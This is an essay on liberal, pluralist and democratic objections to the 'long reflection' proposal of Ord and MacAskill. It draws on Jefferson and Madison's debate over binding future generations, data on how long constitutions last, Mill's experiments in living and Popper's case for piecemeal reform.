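# Liberal, pluralist and democratic critiques of the long reflection

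## What the long reflection is and what its critics object to

The long reflection is a proposal that humanity, once it has made itself safe from catastrophe, spend a long period working out what is valuable before it takes any irreversible step. This period might last centuries, or perhaps much longer. The usual example of an irreversible step is settling other star systems. The proposal's best-known advocates are the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Most of the discussion has been among effective altruists, who use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good, and their critics.

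The worry behind the proposal is that people have been confidently wrong about morality before. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reprints part of an interview in which MacAskill gave the example of Aristotle, a brilliant and morally serious man who thought slavery justified because some people's good lives depended on it. MacAskill infers that people alive today probably hold beliefs their descendants will find just as appalling. If people settled the galaxy now, they would take those beliefs with them, and nobody could easily follow them to correct the mistakes.

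Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, agrees that it makes sense to put a lot of effort into avoiding moral mistakes, but objects to the pause. The dispute is mostly about what a society would have to do, and to whom, to reflect before acting.

### Ord's three phases

Ord set out the idea in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risks, meaning risks that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. These include extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia that nobody can escape. His strategy for humanity has three phases: reach existential security, carry out the long reflection, then achieve humanity's potential.

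Existential security is a condition in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. The "stays low" part is the demanding one, and *What is existential security*, an essay on Ord's definition, goes through his arithmetic. Suppose humanity gets the risk down to 1% per century and holds it there. It can then expect another 100 centuries on average, which is about 5% of the time it has already survived. Now suppose instead that each century's risk is a tenth lower than the last. The chance of surviving every century, however many there are, is

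(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 0.905

The essay adds that a constant risk would also suffice if it were small enough, since 1 in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1% over a trillion years. The same arithmetic shows why security has to come before reflection. At a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity would have only about a 37% chance of reaching the end of a 10,000-year reflection.

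Ord expects this first phase to require major changes to norms and institutions. Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, and the economist Robin Hanson both object that it would also require making some of the decisions Ord wants to postpone.

Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that in the second phase, a secure humanity would have time to consider serious choices, such as how to govern a growing number of planets, or whether all humans should continue to share certain qualities once they can alter their own bodies. It would not have to accept the first answer it found. In the third phase, it would act on its conclusions.

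### How long it would last

*Long reflection*, an entry in an online reference work on effective altruism, lists the proposed durations. Ord's figure is centuries or more. The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, wrote of perhaps tens of thousands of years, and Wei Dai, who writes on philosophy and AI, of thousands or millions.

MacAskill has given several estimates of how long the reflection might last. In the interview that MichaelA reprints, he imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. In another interview from 2018, the Future of Life Institute's *Moral uncertainty and the path to AI alignment with William MacAskill*, he suggested perhaps a million years. In his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he wrote "many centuries". In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) wrote that the process might not take long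 in calendar time, because AI systems far more capable than people could do much of the thinking. He now treats the long reflection as one of several candidates for "viatopia", his word for an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future.

The proposed lengths for the long reflection, which range from centuries to a million years, describe how much time humanity could spare, not how long moral inquiry would take. MacAskill derives his by proportion. A person should think for a while before choosing a career, and a civilisation that may last for billions of years can think for correspondingly longer. Ten thousand years is one hundred-thousandth of a billion years, and the same share of an 80,000-hour working life is 48 minutes.

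Ord makes a similar calculation of what humanity would lose by delay. As the universe expands, galaxies move beyond the reach of any ship, and by his estimate humanity loses about one part in five billion of its potential each year. At that rate, it would lose 0.0002% of its potential in 10,000 years and 0.02% in a million years. That is a small loss if the future is as large as Ord thinks. But the calculation treats humanity as a whole and leaves out the people who would live and die during the wait, who might have preferred to do something else. Much of the liberal criticism is made on their behalf.

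### Lock-in and option value

Lock-in is a state in which some values or institutions become fixed for an extremely long time. Introducing a podcast interview with MacAskill, the host Rob Wiblin gave an everyday example when he promised listeners "the tragedy of 'Happy Birthday' lock-in". Each new guest at a party learns the song because the other guests already know it, and a better song could replace it only if everybody switched at once.

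Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, a response to MacAskill's 2022 book, lists three cases that worry him: a world government, a dominant AI that executes a fixed set of rules, and early settlement in space, where the first arrivals could set the laws on who may use other worlds. In each case, early decisions by a few people could make a single set of values persist for an extremely long time.

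Option value is the worth of keeping choices open until more is known. MacAskill's example is a teenager who has little idea what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep many paths open. To get that education, the teenager gives up years that could have gone to something else. Humanity would also have to give something up to keep its options open, and the case for the long reflection is that this sacrifice is small compared with the harm of locking in a mistake.

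### The parts of the proposal

The proposal combines a period of restraint, a shared inquiry into value, an expectation that the inquiry will produce an answer, and action on that answer. Someone could accept one of these and reject the rest, and critics often address only one or two of them.

The restraint required is the least settled part of the proposal. In 2018 MacAskill described humanity as holding off from going to the stars and from building civilisation in any one particular way. Ord sets a narrower condition, that people should be sufficiently confident in the broad shape of what they are aiming at before each bold action that could lock in much of the future. As Larks notes, it is not clear whether MacAskill's version rules out economic growth, although a ban on interstellar settlement would presumably limit resources eventually. Larks also quotes a suggestion from MacAskill's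 2022 book that goes much further than such a ban, that international norms or laws might have to stop any single country from becoming too populous, so that no one culture could conquer the others.

Besides philosophical debate, MacAskill wants the reflection to include a diversity of cultures with fairly free migration between them, since people who leave one society for another provide some evidence about which is better for them. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he also said that AI systems could offer arguments, and perhaps new moral experiences, while people kept the final judgment. He thought it would be reckless to tell AI systems to work out what is right and then do it.

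Ord's ultimate aim for the long reflection is a final answer to which kind of future is best for humanity. MacAskill is more tentative. He hopes that if there is a correct moral view, very well-informed people with a vast amount of time would converge on it. If they didn't, he would become more doubtful that there is one. His fallback in that case is for part of civilisation to pursue art and flourishing while other parts pursue something else, such as pure bliss.

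Under Ord's proposal, humanity would act once it had enough confidence about the general direction, without waiting for the final answer. He told Fitch that the conversation would have to cover whether to create a unified future or "let a liberal diversity of futures unfold", and whether different civilisations would need a constitution to keep them from destroying one another. He has no fixed view on whether a unified or a diverse future is better. But even if the choice were diversity, somebody would have to make it on behalf of everyone.

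### A strong version and a weak one

How alarming the long reflection looks depends largely on how much of it anyone would enforce. In the strong version, a global authority halts irreversible change until humanity reaches a consensus. In the weak version, humanity postpones only a few decisions, such as launching the first settlement ships, and people still trade, vote, invent things and have children without needing philosophers' approval.

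Ord is close to the weak version. He told Fitch that the reflection would be a public conversation people could join if they wished, and that many would have other projects to pursue. *For A Deep Reflection*, a recent defence of the idea, reports that he never meant it as a very exact proposal, and concedes that a 1,000-year freeze on progress is not tenable. In 2018 MacAskill described something nearer to the strong version, with ten billion people working on a single research project, but he left open how to organise it and thought it very unlikely to happen.

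The weak version still requires coercion, because if one group with a suitable rocket can end the wait for everybody, somebody has to be able to stop that group. There is also no sharp line between the two versions, since the number of decisions that have to wait depends on how many count as irreversible. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, find the proposal ambiguous in this way. On one of their readings, a long reflection would have to block even modest economic growth, because growth brings radical change. On another, liberal societies have already been reflecting for centuries on what is valuable, and it is hard to tell what the advocates want to add. A defender who settles for the weak version avoids many objections but has to explain what it would add.

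### Liberalism and the three charges

Liberalism can mean a set of institutions or a moral doctrine. Goldstein and Salib mean the institutions: markets, elections, divided power and the individual rights that go with them. Schmidt (2023), in *The Freedom of Future People*, means the doctrine that freedom should be a central goal for future people as well as present ones. Both works nevertheless call their position "long-term liberalism". A related doctrine holds that the state should take no side on what a good life is.

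Someone can support liberal institutions without accepting liberalism as a doctrine. Goldstein and Salib defend markets and democracy because they expect those institutions to produce the most welfare, and someone could agree with them while caring little about freedom for its own sake. It is simplest to use "liberal" alone for the institutions and to name the doctrine when discussing it.

Critics in these traditions bring three charges against the long reflection.

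Critics call the long reflection utopian because it counts on more agreement and cooperation than any society has ever shown. They object mainly to the answer it is expected to reach. MacAskill rejects utopian planning, which he says has a bad track record, but he called the long reflection an "indirect" kind of utopia in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *William MacAskill*.

Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good. Critics who call the long reflection paternalistic object that it would hold back people's projects so that they end up with better values than they would have chosen for themselves. They object to the restraint, and also to acting on the result if dissenters would have to live by it. The charge applies only so far as the restraint is for the benefit of the people under it. A rule that protects later generations from today's settlers may be coercive, but it is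 not paternalistic in this sense.

Neither charge has much force against the shared inquiry alone, since nobody objects to people talking. Critics of the inquiry argue instead that people learn about value by living, competing and correcting their mistakes, and would learn less in an age set aside for thinking. Stocker, for instance, doubts that moral philosophy can make much progress in isolation.

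Legitimacy is an institution's right to make decisions that bind people. Critics who call the long reflection illegitimate argue that no institution has the right to impose such a wait on everyone, or to carry out the reflection's conclusion against the will of those who disagree. This objection grows stronger as the wait gets longer. At 25 years to a generation, a reflection of 10,000 years would bind about 400 generations, and only the people alive at the start could have had any say in beginning it.

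## Whether one generation may bind another, from Jefferson and Madison (1789)

People were arguing about whether the living may bind later generations long before anyone proposed a long reflection. The best-known statement of the problem is *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter Jefferson wrote to his friend on 6 September 1789, when the American constitution was new and the French were drafting their own. Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another, and answered that it has none.

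Jefferson thought that nobody had raised the question before. Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, points out that much of the letter to Madison was commonplace at the time. But Jefferson also tried to calculate the date on which a law loses its authority.

### Jefferson's 19 years

Jefferson started from the claim that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the legal right to use something and keep what it produces, but not to use it up. Jefferson argued that a man's land goes back to society when he dies, so he has no natural right to load it with debts for the next occupant. Otherwise he could consume several generations' harvests in his own lifetime. Jefferson then argued that a society has no rights beyond the sum of its members' rights, so a whole generation can't leave its debts to the next either. He held that one generation stands to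 the next as one independent nation stands to another.

To work out how long a promise can last, Jefferson imagined a generation whose members are all born on the same day, come of age together at 21 and die together 34 years later. At 21 they could take on a debt for 34 years, at 22 for 33 years, and at 54 for only one. Real generations overlap, so he needed a single term that worked from any starting date. He chose the time it takes for half of the adults alive when a law passes to die.

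Jefferson calculated the length of a generation from a table by the French naturalist Buffon, which gave the ages at which 23,994 people had died. If that many people were born every year and died at those ages, the society would always contain 617,703 people, of whom 348,417 would be over 21. Half of those adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounded up to 19 years.

Jefferson concluded that every debt, law and constitution expires after 19 years, and that enforcing one longer "is an act of force, and not of right". In his example, a French generation borrows from Genoa, pays nothing for 19 years, and promises the lenders 12⅝% interest a year forever after that. (If the unpaid interest on a 5% loan compounded for 19 years, the yearly interest would then be about 12⅝% of the original sum.) The borrowers spend the money on food and drink, and Jefferson thought their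 successors would owe Genoa nothing.

Jefferson also considered the objection that later generations are already free because they can repeal any law they dislike. He wrote that the power of repeal might be enough if the majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction. But in practice, he argued, representation is unequal, factions capture the public councils, and bribery corrupts them. A law that most people dislike can therefore survive for a long time if repealing it takes an organised effort.

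### Madison's reply

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, written in February 1790, Madison called Jefferson's idea a great one but gave reasons for doubting it. He granted that nature gives the earth to the living, but only in its natural state. The dead have improved it, and people who enjoy the improvements owe something in return. Some debts also benefit people not yet born, such as a debt taken on to repel an invasion that would have harmed many generations. Madison's test was that later people should owe no more than earlier people had advanced to them, though he added that few of the burdens nations inherit would meet it.

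Madison's other objections were practical. A constitution with an expiry date would never gain the respect that comes with age, factions would form around each renewal, and a late renewal could leave the country with no government at all. If ordinary laws lapsed too, most property rights would lapse with them, and property would lose value as the expiry date approached.

Madison argued that people who don't object to an established law tacitly assent to it. He admitted that this doctrine was dangerous, but he thought Jefferson needed it too. Majority rule is itself a convention that people have to accept. If silence never counts as acceptance, a person who turns 21 isn't bound by any vote, including one to renew the constitution, until they expressly agree that majorities may bind minorities. This seems to be the most damaging point in the exchange, because Jefferson's remedy depends on tacit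 assent as much as inherited laws do.

The French Revolution soon made the quarrel public. Gosseries and Meyer, in *Intergenerational Justice and Its Challenges*, place Jefferson and Thomas Paine on one side and Edmund Burke on the other. In 1790 Burke described society as a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn, which the living may not dissolve as they please. Paine replied in 1791 that each generation must be as free as the ones before it. A defender of the long reflection needs part of each view, because the plan asks the living to act as trustees for people in the far future, as Burke would wish, but its purpose is to leave those people free to reject what the living believe.

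### Consent and the freedom to leave

Philosophers still disagree about whether tacit assent is binding. Otsuka (2006), in *How to be a Libertarian without being Inegalitarian*, holds that a government has authority over people only if they freely consent to it, and that staying in a country doesn't usually show such consent. He quotes David Hume, who compares staying in a country to staying on a ship that a man was carried onto while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. In Otsuka's view, staying would show consent if everyone had a fair share of the world's resources and could either choose among many different societies or withdraw to a plot of land and govern it alone.

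Otsuka also thinks a real democracy would improve if it adopted Jefferson's scheme. Agmon (2016), in *Could Present Laws Legitimately Bind Future Generations?*, doubts that the scheme would secure consent. People who come of age just after a vote, whom he calls the lost generation, would wait up to 19 years for their turn. More frequent votes would shorten the wait but would probably bring more upheaval. People who lose the vote, or who take part only to limit the damage, have not agreed to obey the result either.

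Bertram (2004), in *If the past is another country, how about a declaration of independence?*, suggests that consent may be the wrong place to start an account of legitimacy. That may be right, but Jefferson's complaint doesn't depend on unanimous consent. Someone could reject that standard and still think that people should have a fair chance to change the rules they live under.

### Whether the dead can rule at all

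Gosseries (2021), in *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?*, argues that the dead don't rule the living, because ruling requires enforcing rules as well as making them, and the dead can't enforce anything. When judges apply a constitution from 1789, the living are choosing to keep it. He allows a partial exception where one generation deprives later ones of the means to break a law. A long reflection that dismantled the technology for interstellar travel would be an example.

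Magaña and González-Ricoy (2025) answer that the dead can rule through intermediaries when past lawmakers meant to guide later people's behaviour, and later officials treat the inherited rules as reasons to act and have the power to enforce them. These officials resemble an executor carrying out a dead person's will. The disagreement is partly about the word "rule", since Gosseries accepts that inherited rules tend to persist and can be hard to change. For someone living under an old ban, how hard it is to remove probably matters more than whether the people who made it count as rulers.

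The legal scholar Jed Rubenfeld objects to Jefferson's starting point in *Freedom and Time* (2001), arguing that a people governs itself by making commitments and keeping them over time, rather than by doing whatever it wants at each moment. The philosopher Alessandro Ferrara defends a related view, that a constitution is authored by a people spanning many generations, and the living are only one segment of that people. In *Sovereignty across living generations* (2025), Gosseries replies to Ferrara that the words of the living should outrank the words of the dead, because today's decisions can no longer affect the dead in any significant way. Gosseries agrees that a country that remade its constitution every generation might be badly off, but he attributes this to factors like the burden of constant change and doesn't think the new constitutions would be illegitimate.

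Rubenfeld's view suits the long reflection better than Jefferson's. If humanity were a single people that had committed itself to waiting, a generation born halfway through would be keeping its own commitment. But Rubenfeld has in mind a nation that made a constitution. Humanity has never committed itself to anything in that way, and it isn't clear how it would.

### How long constitutions last

Jefferson's number reappears in modern research on constitutions. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) uses historical data from many countries and an approach borrowed from epidemiology to study why some constitutions last and others don't. An earlier paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007), introduced data on when constitutions began and ended and what they contained, and used it to test which conditions made a constitution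 more likely to end. Wars and other crises did, and the paper's theory treats ambitious executives as a principal threat.

One summary of the book by Elkins and colleagues states that only half of constitutions live more than 19 years. The match with Jefferson is less exact than it looks, though. The publisher's summary gives nine years instead of 19. The legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones treats 19 years as a prediction for the world and finds an observed mean of 43 years in western Europe and North America. University of Illinois' *Well Constituted Constitutions* (2007), which describes the project when it covered some 760 constitutions, gives these averages:

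| Region | Average lifespan of a constitution |
|---|---|
| World | 16 years |
| Africa | about 10 years |
| Latin America | 12.4 years |
| Asia | 19 years |
| Western Europe | 32 years |

An abstract of *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* puts the world mean at 17 years.

Even if the average lifespan of constitutions exactly matched Jefferson's figure, the match would be a coincidence. Jefferson was calculating when a constitution ought to expire because its makers had died of natural causes. Real constitutions often end because of a war or a new leader, and the Soviet Union's constitutions of 1936 and 1977 are examples of the second. So a short average lifespan doesn't show that each generation chose its own rules.

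The data suggest that it would be hard to keep a rule in force for 10,000 years. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports a count by Ginsburg and Melton in which only 14 of the 900 national constitutions ever enacted had lasted 100 years, though many of the others were less than 100 years old. Norway's had lasted 200 years, which Ginsburg and Melton attribute mainly to how easy it is to amend. A 10,000-year deferral would have to last 50 times as long, and a deferral that people can easily amend may not defer anything. Some religious laws have survived for thousands of years, but they mostly bind people who accept the religion, whereas the deferral would have to bind everyone.

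### Four hundred generations

Jefferson and Madison wrote about debts and constitutions, but a decision to wait can also bind later generations. Suppose humanity bans interstellar settlement for 10,000 years while it works out what to do with the galaxy. Roughly 400 generations would have to forgo settlement so that people after them could choose better. Somebody would have to enforce the ban on the 200th generation, just as with an inherited debt.

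A defender can reply that the ban only keeps options open. Nearly all of the galaxy will still be there in 10,000 years, whereas early settlers could lock in its future for everyone. Jefferson's principle gives this reply some support, since a right to use the earth doesn't include a right to use it up. Gosseries also gives it some support by pointing out that destroying an island keeps later people off it more surely than a law against landing there, and that failing to adopt a rule can also lock in the future.

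The options stay open for humanity, but not for most of the people who do the waiting. MacAskill's teenager, who studies now to keep more careers open, grows up and has one of those careers. A woman born in the year 5000 of the reflection who wants to help found a society on another world has only her own lifetime to do it, so if the ban outlasts her, she never gets the chance. The same is true of every generation that lives and dies under the ban.

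How much these people lose depends on what the ban covers. If it stops only settlement ships, most would lose little, because few would ever have gone. If it also stops economic growth or new technology, everyone would lose a great deal.

Under Madison's test, the waiting generations might fairly be asked for something in return for the large benefit of inheriting a safe world and thousands of years of other people's thinking. But they could have most of that without the ban, unless settlement itself put them in danger. The ban mainly benefits people who come after it ends, whereas people who pay off a war debt live in the country that the war saved.

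The defender can still fairly answer that some generation will constrain the others whatever happens. If settlers leave early and their values spread with them, every later generation has to live with the result, without having been consulted either. A wait that people can end looks like the smaller imposition, but it is still an imposition, and calling it "keeping options open" obscures who bears it.

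### Letting each generation renew the wait

Jefferson's remedy would be to let the ban lapse in every generation unless the living renew it. That would deal with the complaint that dead people had made the rule, but it would not help those who lose the vote, including most of the people who wanted to leave. Nor could the losers be said to have consented tacitly under Otsuka's conditions, which require somewhere else to go, because a worldwide ban applies everywhere and closes the one exit they want.

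Renewal also makes it unlikely that the wait would last. If the first generation adopts the ban, 399 later ones must renew it. Suppose that each renewal has a 99% chance of passing and that the votes are independent. The chance that all of them pass is

0.99³⁹⁹ ≈ 0.018

or about 2%. For an even chance of reaching the end, each vote could have no more than about a 1 in 576 chance of failing. The votes wouldn't really be independent, since people who grow up under a ban may come to see it as normal, or may come to hate it. But 399 successes in a row is a lot to ask of any electorate.

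A single failure to renew the ban might end the reflection for good. The next generation can still drop a ban that has been renewed, but it may be unable to call back ships sent out after the ban was dropped. Jefferson's procedure would then let one majority take the choice away from everyone who came later, which his principle was supposed to prevent. Madison's worry about expiry dates also applies, because groups that hoped to leave would have a reason to build their ships in advance, making each vote more tense.

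The alternative is to keep the ban in force unless a generation votes to end it. Fourteen American states do something similar with their constitutions, regularly asking voters whether to call a convention and keeping the old text if they decline. Such a default would make the ban more stable and give people a real opportunity to object, but it would again rely on tacit assent. Agmon's example shows why that wouldn't have satisfied Jefferson. If a foreign country declared that its laws applied in the United States and let Americans repeal them by majority vote, Americans would still deny that those laws had any authority over them.

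Renewal therefore answers part of the charge, but it changes the proposal, because the founders could only recommend a 10,000-year wait and explain their reasons, and each later generation would decide whether to continue it. To guarantee the full period, the founders would need a rule that later majorities couldn't repeal, and constitutional theorists disagree about whether a self-governing people can accept such a rule.

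## Learning by trial and error in an open society, from Mill (1859) to Popper (1945)

Jefferson's complaint would apply to a long wait even if it achieved everything its founders hoped for. John Stuart Mill and Karl Popper give reasons to doubt that it would. Both thought that people learn how to live partly by trying things and correcting what goes wrong, and that discussion alone is not enough. Neither wrote about the long reflection. Mill was attacking the pressure to conform in Victorian England, and Popper was attacking the political ideas he blamed for fascism and communism.

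### Mill's argument from fallibility

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that anyone who silences an opinion assumes they can't be wrong about it. If the opinion is true, silencing it keeps everyone else in error. If it is false, people lose the clearer understanding they would have gained by answering it. Mill thought that most often both opinions are partly true, and the unpopular one contains some truth that the popular one leaves out.

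Mill's example of a wise man who made this mistake was Marcus Aurelius. Mill considered him the most enlightened ruler of his time, yet he persecuted the Christians because he thought their religion would pull society apart. Mill concluded that nobody, however wise, should have the power to stop other people from disagreeing. MacAskill uses Aristotle in a similar way, but concludes that humanity should think for longer before it acts. Someone can accept both conclusions, but Mill's limits what anyone may do to bring about the longer reflection that MacAskill wants.

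Mill also answered the objection that governments have to levy taxes and fight wars on the strength of beliefs that may be mistaken. He agreed that they must act, but thought they could rely on an opinion only while everyone else remained free to refute it. That freedom can't correct an irreversible step once it has been taken, which strengthens the long reflection's case for waiting. But the same problem arises when the reflection ends and humanity is supposed to act on its conclusions.

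### Experiments in living

The book's third chapter, *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well Being*, extends the argument from opinions to ways of life. Because people are fallible, Mill wanted them to try "different experiments of living", so that anyone could test in practice a way of life they thought worth trying. Living in a commune, for example, can teach a person things that reading arguments about communes does not.

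Mill took much of this from Wilhelm von Humboldt, a Prussian scholar who wrote a treatise in the 1790s on the limits of the state. The epigraph of *On Liberty* is Humboldt's sentence on the importance of "human development in its richest diversity". Humboldt held that the purpose of life is to develop one's powers as fully and harmoniously as possible, and that this takes freedom and a variety of situations. This gave Mill a second reason to value experiments, besides the evidence they produce. People develop by choosing, and someone who received the correct way of life from a wise committee would miss that development.

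A long reflection that banned space settlement would rule out some experiments. People could debate what a society on another world should be like, but nobody could go and live in one. Earth still has room for many experiments, and MacAskill's hope for a diversity of cultures with free migration between them is close to what Mill wanted. But experiments on Earth can't show how a society develops over thousands of years when its nearest neighbours are light years away, which is presumably one of the things people would need to know during the reflection.

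Mill attached two qualifications that help the defenders. He allowed experiments only where they don't injure others, and a colony whose descendants might take over much of the galaxy affects more people than its founders. He also valued diversity partly because people are still bad at seeing all sides of a question, and he expected them to dispute fewer and fewer doctrines as they improved. He accepted agreement if people reached it by freely comparing the alternatives, which is the kind of agreement MacAskill hopes for.

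### Popper's case against blueprints

Popper was an Austrian-born philosopher of science who spent the Second World War in New Zealand. He is best known for the view that observations can refute a scientific theory but never prove it, so science advances by finding mistakes. *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) applies a similar idea to politics. People in an open society can criticise its institutions and change them, but they live with a good deal of insecurity, whereas a closed society protects its customs from doubt. Popper's main example of an enemy was Plato. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes Plato's ideal republic as one that would arrest all political and social change and use philosophy to enforce authority.

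Popper had set out the core of the argument in a 1940 lecture. The software blogger leontrolski (2022) reprints it in *Karl Popper on rewrites* as a warning to programmers who want to tear everything down and build perfection. The lecture begins with the case for what Popper called utopian engineering, which he thought was wrong even though it sounds like common sense. On this view, an action is rational only if it serves some end, so politicians should settle their ultimate end, the ideal society, before they do anything else, and then draw up a blueprint and work towards it.

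Popper, in *Utopia and Violence*, an address he gave in Brussels in 1947, explained why he thought it led to force:

1. Science can help people reach an end, but it can't choose the end for them. No amount of physics will tell a scientist whether to build a plough or an atomic bomb.
2. People who disagree about the ideal society therefore can't always settle the matter by argument, and their disagreement becomes rather like one between religions.
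3. A blueprint for a whole society needs a single aim, so the planners have to win over their rivals or crush them.
4. Building the ideal society takes a long time, and people's ideals change along the way. If the planners change course whenever this happens, they may go round in circles and waste everyone's sacrifices.
5. To keep the aim fixed, the planners have to suppress criticism, by propaganda and eventually by violence.

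The first step is easy to overstate. Popper did not think that arguing about ends was pointless, and he said that argument could help a great deal in choosing them. He denied only that it could establish them, or convert someone who prefers shooting to listening. (For the same reason, he thought that a tolerant society couldn't tolerate the intolerant without limit.)

Popper thought that even well-intentioned planners lose the means of finding out whether their plan is working. Rebuilding a society inconveniences many people for many years, so the planners have to ignore a lot of complaints to get anything done. When they ignore the unreasonable complaints, they miss the reasonable ones too.

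### Piecemeal reform

Popper's alternative was piecemeal reform, which means looking for the worst existing evils and fighting them one at a time with limited, reversible steps. His examples included health insurance, arbitration courts and changes to criminal punishment. If one of these reforms goes wrong, it doesn't do much damage, and people can adjust it. Reformers also learn more from changing a single institution, because they can see how it fits with the others. If they change everything at once, they can't tell which change caused which result.

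Popper thought people would agree on evils more easily than on ideals, because the evils already exist. Those who suffer can describe what is happening to them, and everyone else can see that they wouldn't want to change places. He also rejected the utopian comparison between planning a society and designing a factory. Engineers can design a whole factory from blueprints, he argued, only because they have already made many mistakes on earlier, smaller machines, and nobody has that sort of experience with whole societies.

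Popper had a moral objection too. "No generation must be sacrificed for the sake of future generations", he wrote, adding that neither the amount of happiness promised nor the number of generations who would enjoy it makes any difference. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* opens with this passage and uses it to argue against the view that the far future should dominate people's choices today. The passage also applies to the argument that a long wait is a tiny loss compared with humanity's whole potential, since Popper rejected such comparisons of totals. But he was writing about misery, so his objection applies to a wait that kept people poor, not to one that only delayed interstellar travel.

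### Removing rulers without bloodshed

Popper's theory of democracy likewise replaced a question about the best choice with one about correcting bad ones. In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, an article for *The Economist*, Popper (1988) complained that political thinkers from Plato to Marx had asked who should rule. Plato's answer was the best people, and Marx's was the workers. Popper wanted to ask instead how to set up a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. According to *Who Should Decide?* (2010), his reason was that reliably wise and good governments are hard to find, so institutions should limit the damage that bad ones do.

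Democracy passes this test because a majority can dismiss the government, even though majorities are often wrong. Popper rejected the idea that the people have a right to rule, and he called the principle of legitimacy "vicious". He would therefore have asked how people could remove an authority that enforced the long reflection if it turned out badly, rather than whether it had a right to enforce it.

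People have an answer to that question if each generation can vote to end the wait, but not if the wait is guaranteed to last 10,000 years. Even an authority that people can vote out is hard to judge when its results take so long to appear. Popper wanted election day to be a day of judgment, on which voters who have lived through a government's policies decide whether to keep it, but nobody who voted to begin a long reflection would live to see what it achieved.

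Popper made one exception to majority rule. He thought no majority, however large, should be able to abolish the arrangements by which people dismiss their governments. A defender of the long reflection could argue for a similar exception for irreversible steps, because they would also deprive later people of the power to correct a mistake. The parallel is fair but inexact, because Popper's exception stops a majority from giving up its power over its rulers, while a permanent ban on settlement would be a rule the majority couldn't remove.

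### Why nobody can predict future knowledge

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history, at least where it depends on new knowledge. What people know strongly affects what happens, and nobody can scientifically predict what people will discover later, because whoever could predict a discovery in full would already have made it. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, a blog post by vmasrani, uses this argument against the whole project of planning for the far future.

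Popper's argument against historical prophecy is a weaker objection to the long reflection than it looks. Defenders agree that nobody knows what the reflection would conclude, and that is why they want to hold it. Popper also accepted that people can predict what will happen under specified conditions, and the claim that a ship travelling close to the speed of light will be very hard to catch is a prediction of this kind.

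The argument is a stronger objection to the list of things that would have to wait. Whether a step is irreversible often depends on what people can do later. A change to the human genome might look permanent in one century and be easy to undo in the next, while an invention that seemed harmless might eventually rule out many possible futures. The authority that drew up the list would be guessing about both, and would probably have to keep revising the list as people learned more.

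### Deutsch and the means of correcting errors

In *The Principle of Optimism*, a chapter of *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch goes further than Popper. He holds that all evils come from a lack of knowledge, so people can solve any problem, within the laws of physics, if they learn enough in time. He rejects both recklessness, which he calls blind optimism, and the precautionary principle of avoiding everything not known to be safe, which he calls blind pessimism. He thinks the most important knowledge in a society's institutions is how to detect and eliminate errors.

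In a passage quoted on the quotation site Quotewise, Deutsch asks whether the duty not to destroy the means of correcting mistakes might be the only moral duty, from which all the others follow. This is hard to believe as a complete theory of ethics, because torturing one person in secret would be wrong even though it would probably leave a society's means of correcting its mistakes intact. The duty is more plausible as a rule that takes priority when people are unsure about everything else.

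Like MacAskill, Deutsch believes in objective moral truth and thinks people make progress towards it, an assumption Popper was more cautious about. But Deutsch also thinks knowledge will always be infinitely far from complete. People could therefore reflect for a million years, improving their moral views the whole time, without reaching the final answer Ord hopes for. They might still be able to act under Ord's weaker condition, which is confidence about the general direction.

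Both sides can appeal to Deutsch's rule. Defenders can say that settlers who locked in their values would destroy the means of correcting them, and critics can say the same of any authority strong enough to hold everybody back for thousands of years. Applying the rule therefore requires a separate judgement about which of these is more likely.

### Whether the long reflection is utopian

In the long reflection, humanity first works out which future is best and only then tries to bring it about, which is the order Popper warned about. The plan also fits a complaint in the lecture that leontrolski reprints, that utopian methods easily become an excuse for postponing action until conditions are better.

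Unlike the utopian planning Popper criticized, the long reflection has no blueprint. Popper's planners suppress criticism because they have already chosen their aim and are partway through building it. During the reflection nobody would be building anything, and the purpose would be for people to criticize ideas and keep changing their minds. The inquiry itself therefore wouldn't lead from ideals to violence in the way Popper described.

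Popper's argument could still apply to the wait itself. Someone has to keep the policy of waiting fixed for a very long time while opinions about it change, and Popper's planners are in the same position at steps four and five. Whoever maintains the policy would be tempted to silence people who think the wait is a mistake.

The danger returns when the reflection ends. According to the 1940 lecture, utopianism makes sense only if there is one unchanging ideal, a rational method for discovering it, and a rational method for finding the best means to it. Ord hopes that something like the first two is true, and MacAskill treats convergence as a possibility to investigate. If most of humanity agreed on a single plan for the galaxy, carrying it out would take far longer than any five-year plan, and the people doing it would have time to change their minds many times. If the plan left them free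 to do so, it would not really be a final answer. But Ord also told Fitch that it might be best to settle millions of worlds, start them off in different ways and let them decide for themselves. Popper would have had little objection to that outcome.

Ord's first phase looks more like piecemeal reform, at least in its aims. Popper feared in 1947 that nuclear weapons might destroy civilisation within a decade, and he supported an international court and police force to prevent wars. He did not consider a project utopian merely because it covered the whole world. Extinction is an odd case for his method, though, because he relied on people who are suffering from an evil to report it, and human extinction would leave no one to do so.

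The long reflection is not utopian in Popper's full sense, but it would become so if it ended in a single plan that nobody could revise. Like Popper, MacAskill rejects utopian planning, but he has also criticised piecemeal reform.

### When one error is final

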